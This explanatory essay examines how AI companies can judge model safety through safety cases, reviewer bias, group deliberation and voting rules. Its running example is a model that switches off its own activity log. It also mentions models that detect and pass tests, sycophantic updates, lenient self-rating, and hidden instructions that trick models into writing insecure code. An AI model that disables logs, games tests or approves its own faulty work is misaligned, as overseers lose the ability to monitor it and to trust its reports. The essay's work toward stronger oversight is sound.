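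Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a fleet that loses an aircraft to a particular fault once every 50 years on average has about a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. Confirmation bias was only part of the problem. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cost-cutting, and he found that BAE had misled its customer about how much work it had completed.

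Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discussed the Nimrod in a 2011 paper on safety cases and advised trying to show that the system is unsafe. Engineers who do this start with an accident and work backwards through the ways it could happen. A team reviewing an AI model might start with the model hiding its actions from the people in charge of it, then ask what would make that possible and whether any test has ruled it out. If the team fails to show that the model is unsafe, that is better evidence of safety than a collection of favourable results, but only if the team tried hard.

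Nobody has shown convincingly whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little evidence, though most practitioners think safety cases work. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind people what they were for.

### Writing the doubts into the case

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) try to build Leveson's kind of scepticism into the safety case. The people writing the case must search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument, and record how they dealt with each one. They can refute the doubt by showing that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk after considering how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Until they have done one of these, every claim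 that depends on the disputed step counts as unsupported, including the main claim that the system is safe.

Suppose a team claims that its model never switches off its log without permission, and its evidence is 300 clean runs of short jobs. A colleague objects that the jobs were too short. The team could run long jobs and refute the objection if it finds no incidents. It could repair the case by limiting customers to short jobs. Or it could release the model for all jobs and tell the executives that nobody knows how it behaves on long ones. In an ordinary safety case, the team could instead leave out any mention of long jobs.

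Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to ask how likely their evidence would be if the claim were false, the question that people with confirmation bias tend to skip. One measure they recommend is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and below 0 for evidence against the claim.

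A sound model passes the earlier test 90% of the time and a faulty one 20%, so a pass scores 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64, as evidence that the model is sound. If the faulty model can often detect the test and so passes 60% of the time, a pass scores only 0.2. In the earlier GPT-4o example, where 60% of sound updates and 90% of sycophantic ones would please users, a good A/B result scores −0.2 as evidence that the update was sound.

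Wording claims so that they rule out unreported failures can also help. "The system passed 100 tests" is true of almost any system that has been tested enough times, however often it failed in between. Bloomfield and Rushby would change this to "the system passed 100 tests in a row and had no other failures." A team that had rerun a test until its model passed could not honestly make that claim.

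It is less clear how much confidence a team should gain from resolving its doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the listed doubts a team has resolved, such as nine out of ten. But the method doesn't define how much confidence each one adds, and a team could improve its score by listing trivial doubts and resolving them. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt should make people more confident than they were before they thought of it. It probably should if the doubt had a real chance of being correct and the check could have shown that.

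Engineers have used Assurance 2.0 mainly for conventional systems, though SRI International, the research institute where Rushby works, lists a Google DeepMind safety case among its applications. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and managers to use its ideas. They present no experiment comparing their method with an ordinary safety case, and support it mostly by reasoning.

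### Small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more and shut down the model within another day. Including the assumptions behind these steps, the argument had seven parts, all of which had to hold.

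If the seven parts are independent, the chance that they all hold is the product of their individual chances. A developer that wants to be 95% confident in the claim therefore needs about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If its confidence in just one part falls to 90%, its overall confidence falls to about 86%. If it is 95% confident in each part, its overall confidence is only about 70%.

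Slight optimism about each part of a safety argument can greatly inflate confidence in the whole. If an argument depends on seven independent parts, and the right figure for each is 97% but a slightly optimistic team puts each at 99.3%, the team will report 95% confidence when it should report 81%. The chance of failure will then look about a quarter of its real size, yet a reviewer would struggle to prove that any of the seven figures was wrong.

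The parts of a real argument are seldom independent, since the same staff and budget may support several of them. This dependence hardly matters when confidence in each part is high. If confidence in each of the seven parts is 99.3%, confidence in the whole argument is between about 95% and 99.3%, no matter how the parts are related.

A more serious objection to this arithmetic is that a team can get a better figure by leaving out an assumption, because every uncertain step included in the argument lowers the total. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby let people raise the figure by hand to compensate, but the result then depends on the same people's judgement again. The calculation is better for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether a model is safe.

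### Do opposing biases cancel out?

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a safety case be searched for defeaters first by its writers, then by colleagues who didn't work on it, and then by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where a defence lawyer and a prosecutor each argue one side. Challengers will be biased too, but in the opposite direction, so Barrett and colleagues expect the two biases to cancel out or at least substantially correct each other.

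Outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident, and someone involved in the review thought it helped that the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. This one case is a good reason to use challengers, but it doesn't show that their biases cancel out the developers' biases.

If the person deciding trusts the team and the challengers equally, the two sides' errors cancel exactly only when the challengers overstate the evidence by the same factor that the team understates it. In the earlier example, a report is four times as likely to come from a faulty model as from a sound one, but the team treats it as only 1.5 times as likely. A challenger would have to treat it as nearly 11 times as likely for the compromise to be four (since 1.5 × 10.7 is about 4 × 4). If the challenger treats it as six times as likely, the compromise is three,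 which is closer to the truth but still too low.

Arguments between the team and its challengers may not expose errors that both sides share. If both trust a faulty grading script, they can argue for weeks without either side mentioning it. Colleagues at the same company probably share many such assumptions. The process is also less impartial than a trial, because a judge has no stake in the verdict, whereas the executives who hear both sides benefit from selling the model. And a challenger who objects only because it is their job may, like a devil's advocate, be less convincing than someone who really disagrees.

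Challengers can also raise too many doubts, especially if the company judges them by how many they find. Suppose a model has four serious faults, and the team has time to investigate ten doubts but can't tell in advance which are serious. If one challenger lists 40 doubts, including all four faults, the team will investigate an average of one fault. If another lists only 12 doubts, including three of the faults, the team will investigate an average of 2.5, so the shorter list is more useful even though it misses a fault.

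As a partial answer, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking the doubts. A team would start with those that are likely to be correct, would most weaken the argument and would take little effort to settle. But if the project team makes these estimates, it will put any doubt it finds far-fetched at the bottom of the list, and may not get to it before the release. The challengers could make their own estimates, and the company could record whose turn out to be more accurate.

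Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could also write a counter-case, which argues that the system has not been shown to be safe. This team needs only one strong doubt to succeed. Two teams working separately may argue about different things, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend starting from the original safety case and turning each of its claims into a possible doubt.

### Checking a model that is usually right

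Reviewers may also trust a model because it has a good record. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking the answers of an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial answer, talked to a chatbot and then gave a final answer. The chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half of the participants also read arguments the chatbot had written for both answers before they talked to it.

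Participants ended up with 71% of their answers right, so they would have done better by copying the chatbot, which scored 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often. This would be valuable, because a reviewer is there to catch the model's mistakes, and it fits the 1984 finding about considering the opposite. However, it came from an exploratory analysis, and reading both arguments made people's final estimates of how likely they were to be right less accurate overall.

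The second study gave people more time and better resources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. The freelancers who received it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

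After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The same was true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for one part of an answer became more confident in the whole answer. If a Lojban translation had six words right and one wrong, for example, looking up the six would be reassuring.

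Confirmation bias isn't the only possible explanation, since people can also misread a law textbook without seeing an AI model's answer. The research also did some good, because the freelancers moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong than when they were right. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether researching without the model's answer is better. Still, it would take a safety reviewer little effort to write down what a test result seems to show before reading the model's or the project team's explanation.

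In 2026, Recchia and colleagues cautioned that the failure of two simple methods is weak evidence that more elaborate ones would fail. Their participants weren't experts, and safety reviewers usually have more than 20 minutes. But an engineer who has watched a model behave well for months has even more reason than those participants to expect it to be right.

### Models that judge their own work

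Developers increasingly ask AI models to help check code, actions and other models, but these models can be biased too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models can be too lenient with their own work. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated the same work both as a user's submission in a new conversation and as the model's own earlier reply, so the quality of the work couldn't explain any difference in the ratings.

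In a coding test, when code was rated in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working piece of code got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when a model rated code in the same reply in which it wrote it. Models were most lenient toward faulty code, where leniency did the most harm.

The researchers also hid instructions in programming projects that tricked models into writing insecure code. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have just leaked the document itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

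The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually written the code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Letting a model reason more before answering didn't reliably help. The remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the rating there.

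A developer could easily overlook the need for this remedy, because developers often test an AI checker on a fixed set of examples written by people or by other models. In the coding test, a checker scored 99% on another model's code but 89% on its own code, so a developer who tested it only on the other model's code would expect it to catch more of its own faults than it does. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and the effect could be larger or smaller in tasks that last for hours.

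A model also has the same knowledge and the same gaps in a new conversation. If it wrote insecure code because it didn't recognise the danger, it may approve the code for the same reason. Asking many copies of the model doesn't solve this problem. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of an OpenAI model play different experts and estimate how likely various doubts about a safety case were to prove correct. The copies gave a 66% chance to the doubt that evaluators under pressure might bias their tests. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. That shows the method is consistent, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

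## When does deliberation among several groups help?

People from different parts of a company usually have different gaps in their knowledge, unlike copies of one AI model. In the case of the model that switched off its log, the project team knows how it trained the model, and safety researchers know whether other models have done something similar. Security staff know who could take advantage of a missing log, policy staff know what records the company has promised to keep, and a specialist in logging software knows what usually makes a log stop. In one discussion, they could combine this knowledge and catch each other's mistakes. Experiments suggest that groups are often good at catching mistakes but bad at combining what their members know.

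### Other people's arguments

In a 2011 article, *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and protect themselves from bad arguments, so people look hard for reasons on their own side and check other people's reasons more strictly than their own. On this view, confirmation bias does most harm when someone reasons alone, because nobody objects. In a group that disagrees, the bias can help people divide the work, since each person builds the best case for one answer and the others look for its flaws.

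Trouche and colleagues tested part of this in 2016. People solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then judged what they thought were other people's explanations, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. Claims about why reasoning evolved are hard to test, but a company only needs to know how people treat each other's arguments.

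Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a version of Wason's card puzzle about vowels and even numbers. Three of the 32 students who worked alone (9%) got it right, compared with 15 of the 20 groups of five or six who talked it over (75%). Later experiments have also found that groups do much better than individuals at this puzzle.

Some groups must have worked out the answer by arguing, because more of them succeeded than would have by copying a member who already knew it. A group of that size has only about a 40% chance of including anyone who would have solved the puzzle alone, so copying would have led about 40% of groups to succeed.

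However, the card puzzle suits groups unusually well, because once someone points out that a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, everyone can see that it's true. Some questions in a safety review are similar, such as whether a disk was full when a log stopped. But nobody can prove in a meeting how serious a missing log is. Collins's *Group deliberation* cites reviews that found groups generally judge more accurately than their typical member but less accurately than their best one. One review found that groups did about as well as their second-best member. That is a fairly good result, since a company seldom knows beforehand whose judgement will be best.

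### What only one person knows

A group can argue well and still choose badly if nobody mentions the facts that matter. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained how this happens using an example of three people choosing between two options. The table adapts their example to a model's release, with seven reasons to delay and four to go ahead, all equally convincing.

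| | Reasons to delay that they know | Reasons to release that they know | Which option looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | 1, 2, 3 | All four | Release |
| Security | 1, 4, 5 | All four | Release |
| Policy | 1, 6, 7 | All four | Release |
| All three together | All seven | All four | Delay |

Each person knows the same four reasons to release the model and only three to delay it, so they all start out in favour of release. If they told each other everything, they would find seven reasons to delay and four to release, and would change their minds. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best choice alone even though the group has all the facts it needs.

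Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to pick the best of three invented candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read all of that candidate's bad points but only two of his good points, a different two for each member. Only 18% of these groups chose him, even though the members together had all eight good points and the instructions warned that their information might differ.

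Discussion sometimes made the groups' judgments worse. In one version of the study, the facts known to every member favoured a particular rival. Support for that rival rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it, while support for the best candidate fell from 25% to 20%. When the facts were split among members, only seven groups chose the best candidate, and each happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

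Part of the problem is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If everyone has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to one person has a 30% chance of coming up, a fact known to four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact known to eight has a 94% chance. A bigger meeting therefore makes people more likely to hear what they already know, but it helps them hear something new only if the newcomers bring facts of their own.

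In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. They also found that groups that mentioned more of their members' unique facts tended to decide better, with a correlation of 0.56, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). The correlation was only 0.25 for how much of the discussion focused on those facts. This suggests that mentioning every unique fact matters more than discussing a few of them at length, though correlations can't prove it.

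Even a group that shares all its information can miss the best option, because confirmation bias leads members to give more weight to facts that fit their initial preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate by Faulmüller and others that almost half of groups would miss the best option for this reason alone.

Motivation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) found in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that paying groups for the right choice didn't solve the problem. They note that people may have too many facts to remember and tend to recall the ones that favour their first choice. Nicholson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which making groups answer to an outside audience didn't help either. A company therefore can't expect a discussion to go well just because everyone in it cares about safety.

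Hidden-profile experiments are deliberately hard because the researchers split up the facts so that most people start with the wrong answer. A company's facts may not be split so awkwardly. Staff can also guess that a security engineer has looked at the disks and ask her about them, while students in a laboratory can't tell who knows what. In one experiment, groups shared more information and made better decisions when they knew which subject each member knew about.

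But safety reviews may well have hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone shares are more reassuring than the facts as a whole. Almost everyone at the company will have heard the model's headline test scores and the project team's explanation of an incident, while perhaps only one tester knows about an odd result.

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), as summarised by Nicholson and colleagues, argue in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* that a group can outperform an individual if its members know different things and don't favour some of those things over others when they talk. If all the members have read the same summary, they can still find flaws in it when they meet, but they can't add any facts.

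How a group sees its task may also affect whether deliberation helps. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed who did it. Groups that thought they had enough evidence to solve the case found the culprit more often than groups that thought they could only make a judgement. Asking reviewers "What stopped the log?" may therefore work better than asking "How worried are we?" But if the evidence to settle the first question doesn't exist yet, asking it could make reviewers too sure of an answer.

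### When everyone already agrees

Reviewers from different departments may still share the same opinion. In experiments published in 2000, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues studied which further information groups wanted after their members had made an initial choice. The more members had chosen the same option, the more strongly the group preferred information that supported it. Managers did this too. Groups whose members all agreed were more one-sided than one would expect from how each member behaved alone, apparently because agreement made them more committed and confident.

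If security and policy staff have already accepted that a software glitch stopped the log, their presence may only make the project team more confident. A company should therefore consider what people think before the meeting as well as where they work. It should also be wary of sending everyone the project team's explanation in advance, because that could turn several independent views into one.

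The best-known account of too much agreement is groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in a 1972 book. He argued that President Kennedy's advisers approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 because their close-knit group valued unity above critical thought. Members kept their doubts to themselves, took silence for agreement and pressured anyone who objected.

Later researchers have doubted much of this. Janis mostly chose decisions that he knew had gone badly and looked for signs of groupthink in them. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* points out that people tend to judge a decision too much by its outcome. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, using records that had become public since Janis wrote, argued that Kennedy's political worries explained the invasion better than groupthink did. Laboratory tests haven't consistently found that close-knit groups decide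 worse. Before the Challenger launch, which some writers also blame on groupthink, Thiokol's engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them.

Janis's advice to leaders has better support than his theory as a whole. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, some leaders announced their own solution at the start, while others held back and encouraged discussion. Groups whose leader held back suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. The closeness of the group made no clear difference.

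How well a group deliberates can also depend on what it values. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups that valued critical thought did better on a hidden profile task than groups that valued consensus. So a safety review team may do better if it values critical questions over consensus.

### Appointed critics and real ones

If nobody disagrees, a company can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three versions of this role with a person who really held the minority view. People came up with more and better ideas in response to the real dissenter than to any of the devil's advocates. In related work, Nemeth and others found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for their original opinion. Hearing someone play the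 part may make them feel they have dealt with the other side.

Devil's advocates have done better in other experiments. In one that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also reported more personal friction. In another, each member had to argue for a different candidate. These groups discussed more of the unshared facts but did not make better choices.

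*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option if their members had disagreed at the start and one also played devil's advocate. An appointed critic may therefore work better alongside real disagreement than in place of it.

*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, describes a more demanding exercise. Someone who supports a decision spends several days writing pages on why it is wrong, then answers questions about what they wrote. This resembles a counter-case, and the effort could make the writer take the objections seriously. The exercise would be excessive for a minor fault but reasonable before a company releases its most capable model.

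An AI company often already has a real dissenter, the person who reported the problem. The group can easily leave this person out, especially if they are junior, once their report has gone to a manager. Inviting them takes little effort and lets the group ask about details missing from the written report. Even if the dissenter turns out to be wrong, the others will have had to explain why.

### A procedure for the discussion

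These findings suggest that a group should keep facts and opinions apart for as long as it can.

Before the meeting, each person privately writes down what they know, how likely they think a serious fault is, and why. People who try to recall relevant information beforehand are more likely to mention facts that only they know, according to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also listed their concerns alone before discussing them.

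The chair collects the estimates but doesn't reveal them yet, because knowing others' preferences can lead to worse decisions. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people who knew nothing of the others' preferences solved a hidden profile 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw made-up preferences. In face-to-face meetings, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts first, but only 7% when they exchanged preferences first. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin with people saying what they prefer.

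Writing down an estimate could make people reluctant to change it. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, at least for puzzles, because Moshman and Geil's groups did no worse when their members had first tried the card puzzle alone. A percentage may also be easier to revise than a vote for or against release.

Next, each group reports what only it knows. The chair can prepare by comparing everyone's notes and marking any fact that appears in just one set. Writing these facts where everyone can see them keeps people from having to rely on memory. This step is based on the finding that groups decide better when they bring up more of their unique facts.

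The project team answers questions but doesn't chair the discussion. It usually knows the most about the model, so leaving it out would lose a lot of information. But a chair decides how to phrase the question, who speaks and when to stop, and a biased chair could misuse any of these powers without noticing. No experiment seems to have tested this rule in a safety review. The case for it rests on the effects that framing and stopping rules can have, and on Flowers's finding about leaders who push their own solution. Mercier and Sperber's argument also suggests that the team will learn more from other people's questions than from reviewing its own reasoning.

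The group then argues about what the facts mean, starting with whoever disagrees most with the likely conclusion. If nobody disagrees, it can hold something like a premortem. Nicholson and colleagues tried a similar exercise with groups making a hiring decision, and it improved both the sharing of facts and the decisions. In another experiment, groups did better when they made a specific plan to review the advantages of rejected options just before the final decision than when they only promised to do so.

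Leaders give their opinions last, but they should report facts at the same time as everyone else. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* explains that experts, leaders and other high-status people are more willing than others to share information that only they have, perhaps because they have less need to impress anyone. A leader who stayed silent throughout would therefore withhold useful information from the group. Before the leaders give their opinions, everyone privately writes a second estimate, and the chair then reveals both sets of estimates.

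No AI company appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from students in short experiments. Among Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's face-to-face groups, 60% of those using the better method still reached the wrong answer. The procedure also takes time, so it makes little sense for a fault that one engineer can check in ten minutes. If a model is already causing harm, someone should stop it before the discussion. If the issue involves instructions for making a weapon, the company may have to keep the group small.

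### From a missing log to a written record

Suppose a tester reports that a model's log stopped during three long programming jobs. The project team suspects a known bug in the logging software. A manager from an unrelated product chairs a discussion among a project engineer, the tester, a security engineer, a policy adviser, a logging specialist and the executive in charge of the release.

Everyone's notes include the three incidents, the known bug and 200 short jobs in which the log stayed on. The tester estimates a 40% chance that the model stopped the log itself, while the other five estimate between 5% and 15%. If the meeting began with these estimates, the tester would be outnumbered five to one before anyone had mentioned a new fact.

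The chair instead asks for the facts that appear in only one person's notes. The logging specialist says the bug occurs only when a disk is full. The security engineer says the disk was full in one of the three jobs and more than half empty in the other two. The specialist hadn't seen the disk records, and the security engineer didn't know the bug needed a full disk. Together, the two facts show that the bug can explain only one of the three incidents.

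The project engineer adds that the team had recently trained the model to finish jobs faster, and the tester has a record of the model remarking that logging slowed it down. These facts suggest why the model might have switched off the log, but they don't show that it did. The policy adviser reports that the company has promised customers a complete log. The executive says the first customers plan to run jobs of up to 20 hours, which makes the 200 short jobs much less reassuring.

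The tester then asks the project engineer what else could have stopped the log. The engineer says that an update to the logging software in the same week might have introduced a second bug. Nobody in the room can rule this out, and only someone who knew the software's history would have thought of it.

In the second round of private estimates, the project engineer gives 35%, the tester gives 80% and the other four give between 55% and 65%. The executive writes down 55% when everyone else writes their estimates, but explains it only after the others have spoken. The group then agrees on a test that could tell the two explanations apart, and the chair records the findings.

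| Part of the record | What the group writes |
|---|---|
| Agreed facts | The known bug can explain one incident but not the other two. |
| Open question | Did the model stop the log, or did a second bug do it? |
| Estimates | Each person's figure before and after the discussion, with reasons. |
| Possible harm | Customers could lose the record of what the model did in jobs lasting up to 20 hours. |
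| Next test | Run 300 long jobs on machines with spare disk space, using the logging software from before the update. Keep a separate record of the model's commands where the model can't reach it. |
| What would count | If the log stops after a command from the model, the model did it. If it stops without one, the cause is probably another bug. |

The record goes to whoever decides on the release. It includes the individual estimates because their average, about 59%, would hide the reason for the disagreement. The project engineer estimates 35% and the tester 80%, largely because they disagree about how likely a second bug is, and the next test can help settle that.

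## Should a safety issue be settled by consensus, a vote, a veto or one decision-maker?

After a group has discussed a safety issue, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Many people would like the group to decide by consensus. The effect of that rule depends on whether everyone has to agree to release the model or to delay it, because one person can block whichever choice requires everyone's agreement.

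In the example of the missing log, the project engineer's final estimate of the chance that the model had switched it off was 35%, and the tester's was 80%. Suppose the engineer is the only one of the six who wants to release the model before the next test. The release is delayed under the first rule but goes ahead under the second, although the same five people object in both cases. A company that adopts a consensus rule therefore has to specify what happens when people don't agree.

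### Counting objections

Suppose five reviewers examine a model separately. Each has a 70% chance of spotting a serious fault if the model has one, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. The table shows how often the company would hold the model back, depending on how many objections it requires.

| Objections needed to hold the model | Faulty models held | Sound models held |
|---|---|---|
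| One | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two | 97% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

All five reviewers miss a fault only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), so a rule that needs one objection holds back nearly every faulty model. But it also holds back 41% of sound models, because all five reviewers pass a sound model only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The chance that a majority objects to a faulty model is the sum of the chances of three, four and five objections: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 84%.

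Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are faulty. Requiring two objections to block a release, instead of three, would catch about 13 more faulty models and hold back 66 more sound ones, or about five for each extra fault caught. Going from two objections to one would catch only three more faulty models and hold back 295 more sound ones, or about 100 for each. So letting any one reviewer block a release makes sense here only if a missed fault does more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless delay. That could be true if the model might help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if it just writes emails badly.

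A company can also limit how long a false alarm delays a release. For example, one objection might add three days of testing, while two would stop the release until someone had explained the problem.

These figures assume that the reviewers are interchangeable, which they often aren't. Suppose only the security engineer can recognise a certain fault. She spots it 70% of the time, and the other four reviewers object only by mistake, 10% of the time each. A majority vote would hold back the faulty model about 4% of the time, while giving her a veto would hold it back at least 70% of the time. When recognising a danger takes specialist knowledge, it is better to give the specialist a veto than to rely on a majority vote.

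### When reviewers influence each other

Real reviewers read the same summaries and notice what their colleagues think, and the next table shows the effect of each. In the third column, all five reviewers rely on the same briefing in half of the reviews and so reach the same verdict, which is right as often as a single reviewer's. In the last column, the reviewers judge the model separately, but each one who sees a problem stays quiet half the time because everyone else seems satisfied. Each cell gives the share of faulty models held, then the share of sound models held.

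| Objections needed | Independent reviewers | Shared briefing in half of reviews | Half of objectors stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% / 41% | 85% / 25% | 88% / 23% |
| Two | 97% / 8% | 83% / 9% | 57% / 2% |
| Three | 84% / 0.9% | 77% / 5% | 24% / 0.1% |
| All five | 17% / 0.001% | 43% / 5% | 0.5% / almost none |

The shared briefing moves the results of every rule closer to those of a single reviewer, 70% and 10%. If all five reviewers always relied on it, the result would be the same whether the company required one objection or five, and the five would do no better than one.

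When reviewers stay silent, rules that require several objections suffer most. The share of faults caught by the majority rule falls from 84% to 24%, while the one-objection rule still catches 88%. A company that suspects its staff of deferring to each other should therefore require fewer objections before it acts. Alarm can spread in the same way as reassurance, though, and if four people object because a fifth sounded certain, their objections add no evidence.

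### How a unanimity rule changes votes

The voting rule itself may also change how people vote. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who leans towards acquittal might reason that her vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. But if eleven people who heard the same trial think the defendant is guilty, she may well be wrong. So she votes to convict, and if others reason the same way, the jury can convict someone several of its members privately thought innocent.

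The same reasoning applies to a rule under which every reviewer must accept a release. Suppose one of five reviewers starts with a 10% chance of a serious fault and then spots what looks like one. Her finding is seven times as likely if the fault is real, so it raises her estimate to 44%. However, her objection changes the outcome only if the other four accept the release. If they accept it because they found nothing, their four clean results would bring the chance down to about 1%. If she is willing to release any model with less than a 5% chance of a fault, she would then keep her finding to herself.

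If all five did this, nobody's acceptance would mean anything. In equilibrium, where no reviewer could do better by changing only their own behaviour, a reviewer who spots a fault objects about 75% of the time. The company then releases 2.3% of faulty models, compared with 0.2% if everyone objected honestly.

Adding reviewers makes this worse. With twelve, each person who spots a fault would object only about 35% of the time. The company would release 3.5% of faulty models, and the share of sound models it held back would also rise, from 32% to 35%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that adding jurors under a unanimity rule can increase both kinds of error. In their model, adding jurors reduces both if the jury decides by majority.

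The theory that a unanimity rule produces more wrongful convictions than majority rule assumes that people vote strategically. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested it with groups of three or six people voting as juries. As predicted, many people under the unanimity rule voted to "convict" when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups still made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. One likely reason is that a single person who votes honestly can prevent a unanimous mistake.

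Jurors also talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds discussion and mistrials to the model and is more favorable to unanimity. Jurors who want the same thing can tell each other what they noticed and then vote honestly. But when Chen (2002) interviewed Feddersen about his later research in *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen thought unanimity rules didn't encourage discussion as well as some people had supposed.

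Reviewers at an AI company may want different things, because some of them gain from a release and others don't. The company can avoid much of the problem this causes by asking each reviewer privately for their findings before anyone votes, as in the procedure described earlier. A reviewer who spotted a fault then reports it as a fact, without having to work out whether her objection would decide the vote.

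### Consensus as a way of working

Consensus can also be a style of discussion in which members look for a conclusion they can all accept. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared this style with two kinds of structured disagreement. In dialectical inquiry, half of a group wrote a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the other half wrote an opposing recommendation based on contrary assumptions. In devil's advocacy, one half made a proposal and the other half criticised it. The two halves then had to settle on a joint recommendation.

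Both kinds of structured disagreement led to better recommendations and assumptions on a business case than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. People in a safety review could easily mistake that satisfaction for a sign that they had examined the model well.

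A later analysis suggests that disagreement helped groups use what their members knew. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Members of the consensus groups may have known useful things that never affected the result. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the same methods among fast-rising middle managers, and structured disagreement again did better than consensus.

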